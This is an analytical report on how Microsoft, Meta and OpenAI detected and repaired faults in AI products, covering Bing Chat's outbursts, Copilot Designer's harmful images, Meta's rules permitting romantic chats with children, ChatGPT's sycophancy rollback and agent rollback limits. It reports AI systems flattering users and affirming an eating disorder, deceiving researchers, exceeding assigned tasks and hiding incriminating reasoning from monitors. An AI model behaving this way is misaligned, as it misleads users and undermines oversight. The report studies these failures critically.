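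The case is good evidence for keeping a second set of records, because the company could not have investigated a fault in the first set without them. Outsiders again noticed the problem. Microsoft's account has no dates, but the fault appears to be one that the security specialist Zack Korman made public in August 2025. By Korman's account, Microsoft received the report on 4 July, completed the repair about six weeks later, on 17 August, and did not plan to notify customers. A business that relied on its audit log for legal purposes would have wanted to know about gaps in it, even if nobody had exploited them.

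The transparency report gives no repair time for this or any other fault, and no count of rollbacks. It does describe a support agent on Microsoft's website, whose engineers can pause or reverse changes and halt a deployment that fails its quality tests, but Microsoft does not say whether they have ever had to. The omission matters because goal RS2 of the 2022 standard aims to minimise repair time, and outsiders have no other regular source for judging Microsoft's progress. A yearly median repair time for each level of severity would give attackers almost no useful information, so the good reasons for withholding details of an unfixed flaw do not apply to it.

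### Bing Chat

Microsoft opened Bing Chat, a chatbot built into its search engine, to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023, when the 2022 version of its standard was in force. Business Today (2023) reported that users soon found the chatbot could produce insults, lies and accusations. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, published a long conversation in which it professed love for him. The trouble tended to come in long chats. On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five turns per chat and 50 a day. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service* links this limit to the problem with long chats.

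Microsoft quickly contained the fault, within ten days of the launch, but had not yet repaired it. The limits on conversation length caused fairly little disruption, since Microsoft said most people found their answer within five turns. The company began to relax the limits within days, but according to Business Today it took several months of work before people could hold long conversations without unexpected outbursts from the chatbot.

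Microsoft said in a blog post on 15 February that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that it had not fully foreseen people using the chatbot for entertainment. The standard then required the team to decide whether to support this new use, and shortening the chats was a reasonable stopgap. But a chatbot that invites open-ended conversation will attract people who just want to chat, and it is hard to see why a team listing foreseeable uses would have missed this.

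Microsoft's response looks slower when measured from the first public complaint. On 23 November 2022 a user in India, Deepa Gupta, wrote on Microsoft's support forum that a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but found that they resembled those that Roose and others later received. Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing. It introduced the conversation limits 86 days after Gupta's post, which came 76 days before the launch.

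Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* (2023) credits an outsider, Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic, with finding the post after the launch. Mikhail Parakhin, who then ran Bing, wrote on Twitter that Sydney had run in several markets, mostly India and Indonesia, for a year without one complaint of this type. If Parakhin was describing what the team knew, Gupta's complaint had not reached it. Microsoft had the public feedback channel that the standard requires, but the forum was of little use without the procedure the standard also requires for getting serious reports to people who can act on them.

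The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* draws a harsher conclusion, that the company knew of the flaws and launched anyway. The forum post alone does not prove this, because a complaint can sit on a company's website without anyone in charge reading it. That would be a failure of monitoring rather than a deliberate risk. But according to Business Today, the Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI, which supplied the model, had cautioned Microsoft against rushing it into Bing.

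#### Did the joint safety board approve the tests?

A second dispute concerns the Deployment Safety Board, a joint Microsoft and OpenAI body outside the Responsible AI Standard. Microsoft said in 2023 that the two companies had set up the board's processes in 2021. When a model reached agreed levels of capability, the board was to review it before its first release or its use in another product. GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind Bing Chat, went through this process.

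In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told The New York Times he had heard that Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India in late 2022 without the board's approval, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4. He said the board then learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, but did nothing to stop the wider launch. Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied this, saying that the tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that a predecessor of the board had approved the first GPT-4 release in early 2023.

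Microsoft later contradicted part of that denial by confirming that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), which summarises an investigation in The New Yorker. According to the same summary, OpenAI had advised against the test, Microsoft went ahead without clearance, and a member of OpenAI's board heard of it only informally. As Madhyamam describes it, Microsoft confirmed the use of GPT-4 but not the lack of approval. The evidence for the lack of approval is still the testimony of OpenAI insiders and the documents The New Yorker obtained.

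It is also unclear which model produced the replies Gupta posted. Microsoft told reporters in 2023 that Sydney had used earlier models and that the Indian tests went back to late 2020. If an earlier model produced the replies, the complaint was a weaker warning about GPT-4, although the similar behaviour in February suggests it was still worth following up.

If the insiders are right, Microsoft broke a rule it had helped to write, and nobody enforced it. The board could review only what the companies brought to it, and it apparently could not or did not want to stop the launch once it found out. It is unclear from the accounts whether Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI had reviewed the Indian tests. A test with real customers in one country is a release for those customers, and the standard has no exception for small markets.

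Microsoft's general defence is that some faults appear only in use. Yusuf Mehdi, one of its vice presidents, told the news site Axios in February 2023 that no company can perfect a product in the laboratory, so it has to let the public try it. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, criticises companies for testing products on consumers instead of keeping them in the lab until they are safe, and quotes Mehdi as an example. Mehdi has a point, since laboratory tests rarely include long conversations with people who want to be entertained. But a public trial works as a test only if someone collects the results, and participants ought to know they are taking part. Semafor pointed out that Microsoft did not at first disclose the Indian tests or what it had learned from them, and argued that Microsoft's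 own principle of transparency required at least that disclosure.

### Copilot Designer

Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, repeatedly warned about Copilot Designer, the company's image generator. He did not work on the tool but began testing it in his own time in late 2023. He first reported a technique that he believed could get around the safeguards of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind the tool, and Microsoft told him to take the matter to OpenAI. In December he published an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI to withdraw the model. By his account, he deleted the letter after Microsoft's legal department demanded it. In January 2024 he wrote to members of Congress and to the attorney general of Washington State.

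On 6 March 2024 Jones sent letters to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and to Microsoft's board. His main complaint, which had been that people could get around the safeguards, was now that the tool could produce violent and sexualised pictures in response to ordinary requests. He wrote that he had spent three months urging Microsoft to take it out of public use until it had better protections. He also asked for warnings in the product and a higher age rating for the Android app, which Google's store listed as suitable for everyone. Jones told CNBC that the Copilot team received more than 1,000 feedback messages a day and had the resources to investigate only the most serious problems.

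Microsoft disputed part of this, saying its teams had tested the bypass technique and found that it did not defeat the filters in the company's image products. OpenAI said the same of its own safety systems. On the wider complaint, Microsoft said it had arranged meetings for Jones with the product's leaders and the Office of Responsible AI, and was using such feedback to strengthen its safeguards. If so, the standard's escalation route worked in the sense that the concern reached the office meant to receive it. Jones objected that the product stayed on sale without the changes he thought mattered.

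The first visible changes came by 8 March, about three months after Jones's first reports in December and two days after the story appeared in the press. CNBC found that the tool was blocking several of the requests it had asked about, and that a new message warned users that repeated violations could lead to suspension. Other requests that Jones had criticised still produced violent pictures. Microsoft may already have been working on the filters, so the timing does not prove that publicity caused the change, but it gives employees little reason to believe that reporting a problem internally is faster than going public.

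It is less certain that Microsoft broke its standard. Under the 2022 text, teams should rank problems by severity, so dealing with the worst of 1,000 daily messages first was consistent with it. Jones's request for warnings and a new age rating had a firmer basis, because the standard also requires teams to tell customers about unresolved failures and unsupported uses. The strongest requirement applies when evidence refutes the claim that a system is fit for an intended use. Jones evidently thought he had such evidence about making pictures for a general audience that included children, while Microsoft evidently thought better filters would be enough. Under the standard, the product team and the Office of Responsible AI make that decision, and an employee who disagrees has no right to an independent ruling.

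This is probably why Jones wrote to the board. He asked its Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee for an independent review of how Microsoft handled reports of AI incidents. He also wrote to the FTC, which confirmed that it had received his letter but declined to comment further. The FTC could have opened an investigation and sought an order against Microsoft, but an employee's letter does not oblige it to do either.

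Microsoft has since added more checks to its consumer image tool, Bing Image Creator. Automated judges now examine images after the model generates them, and Microsoft tells users how to report harmful ones. Before Microsoft released the model MAI-Image-2 in spring 2026, staff reviewed more than 2,000 generated images and judged only a very small number potentially harmful, all of them ambiguous. Even if none of 2,000 independent images had been harmful, the true failure rate could still have been as high as about 1 in 670. At that rate, a popular image generator would produce many harmful images a day. The tool therefore still depends on someone reading users' reports, and Microsoft has not published how many it receives or how long they take to be reviewed.

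## Meta's internal rules for chatbot behaviour

Microsoft's critics accused it of falling short of its own standard, but at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, the written rules permitted some of the behaviour that caused the outcry. In mid-August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Global News carried the report as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

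The document, more than 200 pages long, set out which chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's generative AI products, including its general assistant, Meta AI. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it.

### What the rules allowed

The standards let chatbots hold romantic or sensual conversations with children and compliment a child's looks. One example involved an eight-year-old. Chatbots could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable, but that rule did not mention older teenagers.

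Some passages on other subjects were also lax. A chatbot could write false stories about real people if it added that they were untrue, and it could argue that one race was less intelligent than another, despite a general ban on hate speech. Other rules were fairly strict, such as the ban on definitive medical, legal or financial advice. According to the document, the answers it permitted were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". That is reasonable in principle, because a rulebook for training has to define the limit of what is tolerable and answers near that limit rarely look good, but it does not explain why Meta set the limit where it did for children.

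After Reuters sent questions in early August, Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and deleted the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic role play with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said Meta should never have allowed such conversations. He acknowledged that the company had enforced its ban on them inconsistently. Meta did not revise other passages that Reuters had flagged, and it declined to provide the updated document.

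### Were the passages a mistake?

Stone's explanation has some merit, because a document that long and full of examples can easily contain errors. Stone also said Meta had clear policies against content that sexualises children and against sexualised role play between adults and minors, and Meta deleted the passages within about two weeks of the questions.

But the passages look deliberate. Someone wrote sample sentences and chose an age limit, and several departments approved them. A contractor rating a chatbot's answer will probably follow a specific example over a general policy that contradicts it, so the examples probably set the standard in practice. If the passages were a mistake, the people who approved the document either did not read them or did not object, and it is unclear from Stone's statement which happened. It is also not clear that more approvals of the same kind would have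 helped.

### Who had warned Meta

Some Meta employees had raised related concerns more than a year earlier. The evidence comes from a lawsuit that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, filed in December 2023 over harm to children on Meta's platforms. Axios (2025) noted that Torrez was still collecting documents from Meta in August 2025, whereas evidence-gathering in the larger California cases had ended. He could therefore ask for records about chatbots. Briefly's *Meta balked at turning over AI chatbot records in lawsuit* reports the state's allegation that Meta refused to produce all of them. Meta's lawyers argued that the records were irrelevant to the case.

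In January 2026 the state filed internal emails and messages with the court. Aaj News' *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* reports that these indicate Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, approved minors' access to AI companions that safety staff warned were capable of sexual interactions. This claim comes from the state's filing, although the headline attributes it to the court. Storyboard18's *Mark Zuckerberg overruled safety teams on teen access to sexualized AI chatbots* describes a February 2024 summary recording that Zuckerberg wanted fewer restrictions than the safety teams had proposed, though he favoured blocking sexually explicit conversations for younger teenagers. Messages from March 2024 suggested that he opposed parental controls. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* quotes one employee as writing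 that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls". Nick Clegg, Meta's former head of global policy, had warned that sexualised conversations could become a dominant use among teenagers.

Zuckerberg wrote none of these messages, and Stone said the state chose them selectively. They also concern access and parental controls, so they do not show how the passages about children got into the content standards. If they are representative, though, people at Meta could see the danger, but the company had no procedure that gave their objections enough weight.

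Outsiders had also noticed problems. The advocacy group ParentsTogether Action issued an advisory about Meta's chatbot four months before the Reuters report, according to Common Dreams. The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual role play with teenagers. In May 2025 a group of state attorneys general wrote to Meta about its celebrity chatbots. The Idaho Attorney General told residents that Meta had until 10 June to say whether it had removed guardrails to allow romantic or sexual role play. Reuters, which had the internal document, raised nearly the same question two months later.

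### Why monitoring against the rule could not find the fault

Better monitoring would probably not have exposed these passages. A content standard defines which answers are acceptable. Raters apply it to sample answers, and engineers can use those ratings to train both the model and the classifiers that check it. Reviewers then use the same categories to decide whether a flagged conversation broke the rules. If the standard permits a romantic message to a child, the message counts as acceptable at every step. It is unclear how far Meta used this document to monitor finished products, but a company has little reason to use different rules for training and monitoring.

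Suppose teenagers have a million conversations with a chatbot. Of these, 2,000 are romantic, and 200 of the romantic ones are also sexually explicit. Suppose also that a classifier flags a fixed share of the conversations the rule prohibits, and no others. These figures are invented.

| Rule | Share the classifier catches | Violations recorded | Recorded rate | Romantic conversations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
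| Prohibits only explicit conversations | 90% | 180 | 0.018% | 1,820 |
| Prohibits only explicit conversations | 100% | 200 | 0.020% | 1,800 |
| Prohibits all romantic conversations | 90% | 1,800 | 0.180% | 200 |

Correcting the rule finds 1,620 more conversations, compared with 20 from perfecting the classifier. The correction also makes the recorded violation rate ten times as high, although the chatbot has not changed. A manager whose performance review depends on that rate has a reason not to correct the rule.

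A court has criticised Meta's public reporting on its social networks on similar grounds. Meta publishes Community Standards Enforcement Reports, which estimate how common violations of its rules are. In its *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the New Mexico First Judicial District Court found that these reports don't tell the public enough about the risks to young users. It relied partly on an expert, Nathaniel Lubin, who testified that the reports measure Meta's ability to detect problems, not how common the problems are. The reports were also hard to find in the app, where a user had to open a menu, then the help section, then the community guidelines.

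To find a fault in a rule, someone has to judge the product by a standard other than that rule. Outside experts can do this quickly if they can read the rule. Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School told Reuters that she was puzzled Meta would allow some of the material, such as the passage on race, and she distinguished between letting a user post troubling content and producing it. Experts who can only test the chatbot may find a harmful answer, but they cannot tell whether the chatbot broke a rule or followed a faulty one, and the two problems need different repairs.

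Publishing the rules would solve that problem. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in a blog post that he found Meta's secrecy understandable but frustrating, because documents like this are among the best descriptions of how such systems can be expected to behave (Willison, 2025). If the rules were public, some users would search them for gaps, and staff who expected outside readers might write vaguer rules. But Meta could publish the sections on children separately, and for those the drawbacks seem small compared with the benefit of letting parents and paediatricians read the rules before a chatbot acts on them.

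Complaint channels can also help, but only if the staff who handle complaints can uphold one even when the chatbot followed its rules. Otherwise, a parent who reports a flirtatious message will be told that it broke no rules. A company could count such complaints separately and send them to the people who write the rules. Journalists forced the change at Meta, but they depended on seeing a confidential document, and a monitoring plan can hardly rely on that.

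### The repair, from August 2025 to late 2026

The rest of the repair took much longer, because deleting a passage from a rulebook does not change a chatbot that is already in use. Meanwhile, pressure on Meta grew as 44 attorneys general cited the document in a letter and said the conduct appeared to break their criminal laws (NAAG, 2025).

Around the end of August 2025, Meta announced interim changes, including an update to its chatbots to avoid simulated sexual conversations with minors, as *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reports. It also limited teenagers' access to certain AI characters, which are chatbots with distinct personalities, according to AllMind AI. In a letter that could not compel Meta to act, Senator Edward Markey called on the company to go further and end minors' access until it could show that its chatbots were safe. He also requested a copy of the standards by 29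 September (Office of Senator Markey, 2025).

On 17 October 2025 Meta announced parental controls in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025). Parents would be able to switch off one-on-one chats with AI characters, block individual characters and see the topics their children discussed. The controls were due to start on Instagram early in 2026. Meta was already limiting teenagers to characters focused on subjects such as education, sports and hobbies. It had also begun to apply a new standard that its AI should not give teenagers answers that would feel out of place in a film suitable for ages 13 and over.

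Parents can understand the film-rating standard, and therefore dispute a result, far more easily than they could with a confidential document. But it fits conversation poorly. A chatbot can tell a 13-year-old that it loves them, which no film does, even though many films for that age contain love stories. Meta still interprets the rule itself, and in April 2026, after an agreement with the MPA, the US film industry body behind the ratings, it added a note that the MPA neither rates nor endorses Meta's content.

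Meta took its most drastic step on 23 January 2026, when it said it would pause teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide, starting "in the coming weeks". The pause covered people who had given a teenager's birthday and those whom Meta's age-prediction technology suspected of being teenagers. Meta said it was developing a new version of the characters, and a spokeswoman said it did not want to build the parental controls twice, according to Ammon News' *Meta is stopping teens from chatting with its AI characters*. Fortune (2026) noted that Meta had disclosed the pause quietly, in an update to its October post, days before the New Mexico trial. The engineering reason is plausible, but the trial may also have affected the timing.

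Switching off the AI characters for teenagers protects them better than retraining does, because it works even if the retraining fails. But the switch-off came more than five months after Reuters' questions and nearly two years after staff had argued for parental controls. Teenagers could also still use the Meta AI assistant, which the faulty standards had covered too, though Meta says the assistant has age-appropriate protections by default. Meta's post, amended again in April 2026, gave no date for the characters' return.

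Meta introduced parental tools in stages during 2026. In April it began to show parents the topics of their teenagers' AI conversations within its main apps. In July it announced alerts for parents when a chat suggests a risk of suicide (ABC News, *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide*, 2026). On 5 October it extended supervision to the separate Meta AI app. Parents who turn supervision on there can see the topics of the past seven days but not the conversations, and can choose a stricter content setting (Hutchinson, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, 2026). Withholding the conversations gives teenagers some privacy, but a parent who sees a topic such as "relationships" cannot tell whether the teenager asked for advice or the chatbot flirted. Families who never turn supervision on get no information.

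### What Meta must now do

By August 2026 courts had begun to impose duties on Meta. In New Mexico a jury had already found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and set a penalty of $375 million. On 6 August a judge ruled that Meta's platforms had contributed substantially to a public nuisance, meaning harm to the community as a whole. Most of the ruling concerns Facebook and Instagram, but the court also cited testimony about chatbots from Brian Levine, an expert on child exploitation. He described how adults and adolescents could use chatbots to create sexualised interactions, and the dangers to minors.

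KSL NewsRadio reports that the resulting decree lasts five years and includes safeguards for AI chatbots. Torrez says it directly bans romantic and sexualised chatbot interactions with minors. However, the restrictions apply only in New Mexico. Education Week (2026) reported that Meta had no deadline to introduce them and planned to appeal.

Later that month Meta reached a settlement with 51 other attorneys general, which a court must still approve. It lacks the ban on romantic chatbot conversations that New Mexico won, according to Torrez in Gioino (2026), *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*. An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance for five years and may speak to the attorneys general directly, according to OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026). That is a stronger check than Meta's own reports, but if Torrez is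 right about the terms, Meta could pass every audit even if its chatbots had romantic conversations with teenagers outside New Mexico, unless its own rules or another law prevented them. State attorneys general are now turning their attention to other chatbot companies, and Torrez has been drafting a state law on chatbots and children.

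## OpenAI's withdrawal of a ChatGPT update in April 2025

Meta's written rule was itself at fault, whereas OpenAI had a sound one when an update made ChatGPT flatter its users in April 2025. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged *sycophancy*, or telling users what they want to hear. But none of OpenAI's checks before release tested for it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong, so outsiders know more about this repair than about most, though nearly all of the information comes from the company.

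### From release to rollback

The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time. The dates below come from OpenAI's second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins to release the update |
| Friday 25 April | The update reaches all users |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Staff watch usage, internal signals and user feedback, and by Sunday they can see that something is wrong |
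| Late on Sunday 27 April | OpenAI changes the system prompt to reduce the flattery |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI begins a full rollback to the previous version |
| Tuesday 29 April | The rollback ends, about 24 hours after it began |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its second account |

OpenAI does not date the first complaint, but users evidently noticed the change during that first weekend. Some responses were worse than irritating praise. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT supplied. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also been fuelling anger and urging people to act on impulse.

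The time to remediation was about five days from the start of the release to the end of the rollback, or about two days from discovery on Sunday. Detection took roughly three of the five days, the decision to roll back less than one, and the rollback one. OpenAI gives only days, not hours, so each total could be off by most of a day.

The rollback took 24 hours, which was quick compared with the other cases so far. This is an actual time, whereas Microsoft's RS2 only requires teams to document an estimate. OpenAI also gained some time by changing the system prompt. It believed the new wording removed much of the harm on Sunday night, but it published no measurements.

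Neither account mentions any authority that asked for the rollback or received a report of the fault, or any messages to people who had received bad advice. OpenAI wrote in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a five-day fault could reach many of them. Someone who had stopped taking a medicine because the chatbot praised the idea would have learned of the fault only from the news or the company's website.

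### How user ratings weakened the check on flattery

To update ChatGPT, OpenAI takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text, trains it on examples of good answers, and then applies *reinforcement learning*. In this last stage, the model writes answers, a set of *reward signals* scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure things such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and the developers choose how much each signal counts.

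The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change looked beneficial alone but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so their ratings probably pushed the model further toward agreeing with users. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the general problem as a model that learns to look good to the person judging it without giving better answers.

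A small invented example shows how harmless changes can add up. A user describes a plan to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings have weight *w*, the total is

*R* = (1 − *w*) × main signal + *w* × user ratings

| Weight of user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Answer that training favours |
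|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.58 | Honest |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.62 | Honest |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.66 | Flattering |

Suppose that the weight starts at 0.2 and two teams each make a change that raises it by 0.1. Either team, testing its own change, would find that training still favours honesty, but the two changes together would make it favour flattery. OpenAI has not published its real weights, so nobody outside the company can check its explanation, which it worded cautiously. For example, it said it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally.

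### Why the tests did not stop the release

OpenAI had four kinds of checks before it released an update to everyone. *Offline evaluations* scored the model on fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly concerned malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Expert testers talked to the model to see how it felt in use. In an *A/B test*, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with other users'.

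The offline results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. But OpenAI's A/B tests relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had just become a reward signal, so a model trained to earn approval would do well in them. Checks based on Meta's content standards had a similar weakness.

Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. People at OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The company also had researchers working on emotional reliance and on models that mirror their users, but their work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good numbers against the testers' vague unease, and it released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

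The decision to release the update is easier to criticise in hindsight. Experienced testers often dislike something about a new version, and a company that stopped for every hunch would release very little. But OpenAI could have held the update for a few days to find out what was bothering the testers. Users would have lost almost nothing by waiting, because the update was meant to be a subtle improvement.

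### Which promises OpenAI has kept

Willison (2025) found OpenAI's first account rather thin but welcomed the second, comparing it to a good engineering report on a service outage. Like most such reports, it ended with a list of changes. The table combines the main promises from both accounts.

| Promise | Visible evidence by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch | OpenAI reportedly cancelled one model partly over deception |
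| Test for sycophancy before release | Scores for the GPT-5 models |
| Test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec | Published tests of behaviour towards teenagers |
| Announce even subtle updates and explain known limitations | Public notes on at least some small updates |
| Give users more control over ChatGPT's personality | Settings in the product |
| Give hands-on testing more weight in decisions | Outsiders cannot check this |
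| Let volunteers try some updates early | Hard to judge, because OpenAI promised this only for "some cases" |
| Give long-term satisfaction more weight in training | Outsiders cannot check this without seeing the reward signals |

The first promise matters most. In May 2025 OpenAI said it had used its tests for deception and hallucination mainly to track progress, not to block launches. This seems to have changed by September 2026. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the company had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. In internal tests the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, expected a delay, so it was not clear at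 first whether the decision was final. Either way, OpenAI held back a more capable model because of its behaviour.

A worrying result does not always stop a launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its September flagship, discloses that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The new model had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to reveal incriminating information there. OpenAI released it anyway, having found it better behaved overall, and said it was still investigating the problem. Publishing the weakness at launch fits the promise about known limitations. But outsiders cannot tell how bad a fault has to be before OpenAI blocks a release, or whether excessive flattery alone would be enough.

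The evidence on testing for sycophancy is better. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page of benchmark results where lower scores are better, lists 14.5 for GPT-4o and 5.2 and 4 for two GPT-5 models, reductions of 64% and 72%. A fixed set of questions may still miss flattery that builds up over weeks of conversation, especially when the chatbot stores information about the user.

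OpenAI also published tests of GPT-6 Astra based on the Model Spec's principles for users under 18. The tests cover six categories, including emotional reliance. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six, but the test cases are deliberately difficult, so the scores do not measure how often teenagers get a bad answer in ordinary use.

OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected people to notice little difference. It now publishes notes on changes of that size. *GPT-5.5 Instant Update* (tech234a1, 2026) reproduces one from 28 May 2026 about a model whose answers had become more natural and relied less on bullet points. In the same note, OpenAI told users that they would lose canvas, a writing tool, in that model. The note is good evidence that OpenAI announces some subtle updates, but an outsider could hardly prove that it announces them all.

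The personality settings are the easiest promise to verify because any user can try them. In its notice on retiring GPT-4o, OpenAI (2026) mentions a "Friendly" style and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. These give people a choice but offer weak protection against sycophancy, because a person who wants constant agreement can turn the warmth up, and researchers have found that models adjusted to sound warm make more errors.

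### The retirement of GPT-4o

The April 2025 rollback caused users little disruption, because they had had the new version for only a few days. OpenAI found it much harder to withdraw GPT-4o altogether. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, users organised under the hashtag #Keep4o. VentureBeat reports that they valued the older model's conversational tone and emotional responsiveness. OpenAI reversed course within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, and restored the model for paying subscribers.

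On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models now had GPT-4o's strengths and that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. OpenAI did not present the retirement as a safety repair, although families had by then sued the company over suicides (see the next section).

The figure of 0.1% probably understates the group's significance. If OpenAI counted all its users, most of them did not pay for ChatGPT and so could not have chosen GPT-4o. And 0.1% of 500 million, the weekly audience in April 2025, is half a million people. The daily figure may have been lower or higher, but a product with such a large audience can disappoint hundreds of thousands of people by withdrawing something that only a small share of its users choose.

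Users had 15 days to adjust. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that they were planning protests at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and describing people who had built creative work, accessibility tools or emotional connections around the model. In the #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), campaigners accused OpenAI of breaking promises about how long the model would last and how much notice users would get. Organisations on OpenAI's business and education plans had longer to adjust. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, they could keep using GPT-4o inside their own customised chatbots until 3 April, 64 days after the announcement.

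The users who protested suffered a real loss, even if their attachment to the model was unhealthy, and for some of them the change disrupted a way of working. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that the model was known for pleasing people, so the protests may partly reflect the fault. Users' affection for the model no more proves that it was good for them than their thumbs-up ratings did. A company that lets people depend on a product for a year makes any later withdrawal more painful, which is another reason to detect faults early.

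Notice is also a limited remedy, because a company can reasonably give several months' warning before retiring an outdated model but cannot leave a dangerous one running for that long. Withdrawal may also be incomplete. GPT-4o remained available to software developers, and *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes users making their own replacements. These are unlikely to have all of ChatGPT's safeguards.

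### Rollback when an agent has already acted

A sycophantic chatbot might praise a user's rash decision to resign, but an *agent*, an AI system that carries out tasks with other software, could send the resignation letter. OpenAI launched agents called Dots on 29 September 2026, less than a day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra (TechSpot, *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*, 2026). Dots run on the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Their uses include scheduling meetings and making travel arrangements (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*). Each dot has its own computer in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps (Reynar, *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, 2026). It also looks for useful tasks without being asked. One early tester's dot noticed a forgotten invoice, prepared it, and sent it after he approved.

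OpenAI could replace a faulty model behind Dots much as it replaced the GPT-4o update, but the rollback would not undo what the agents had already done.

| What the agent did | What remains after a rollback | What could repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote an email but did not send it | A draft | The user deletes it |
| Changed a shared document | The changed text | Someone restores an earlier copy, if the app kept one |
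| Bought a plane ticket | The booking and the charge | The airline agrees to a refund |
| Sent private information to a stranger | The stranger's copy | Nothing fully repairs it, but the user can warn the people affected |

For the most serious actions, then, companies have to rely on prevention instead of the rollback they can use for a chatbot. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, a general help page on connected apps, describes four permission levels. ChatGPT can ask before it reads or changes anything, read freely but ask before changes, carry out low-risk actions without asking, or carry out all supported actions. OpenAI treats actions that are "difficult to undo", such as sending messages, deleting files and making purchases, as candidates for extra review. The standard account-wide setting does not offer the most permissive level, though users may be able to choose it for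 a particular app.

Users can also disconnect an app, which stops future access. The help page describes no way to reverse an action that ChatGPT has completed, understandably, because OpenAI cannot take back an email that someone has read or force a shop to accept a return. A user who taps "Allow" in a hurry may therefore miss the last chance to prevent harm.

Dots have their own confirmation policy and a second safeguard called auto-review, in which a separate model checks certain actions and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. OpenAI tested how well the agents kept to their limits in 49 simulated tasks where something, such as the user's permission, changed halfway through. The agents responded properly in 45. They passed all 17 cases in which the permission explicitly changed, which is encouraging, but with so few trials the true failure rate could be as high as 16%, at 95% confidence.

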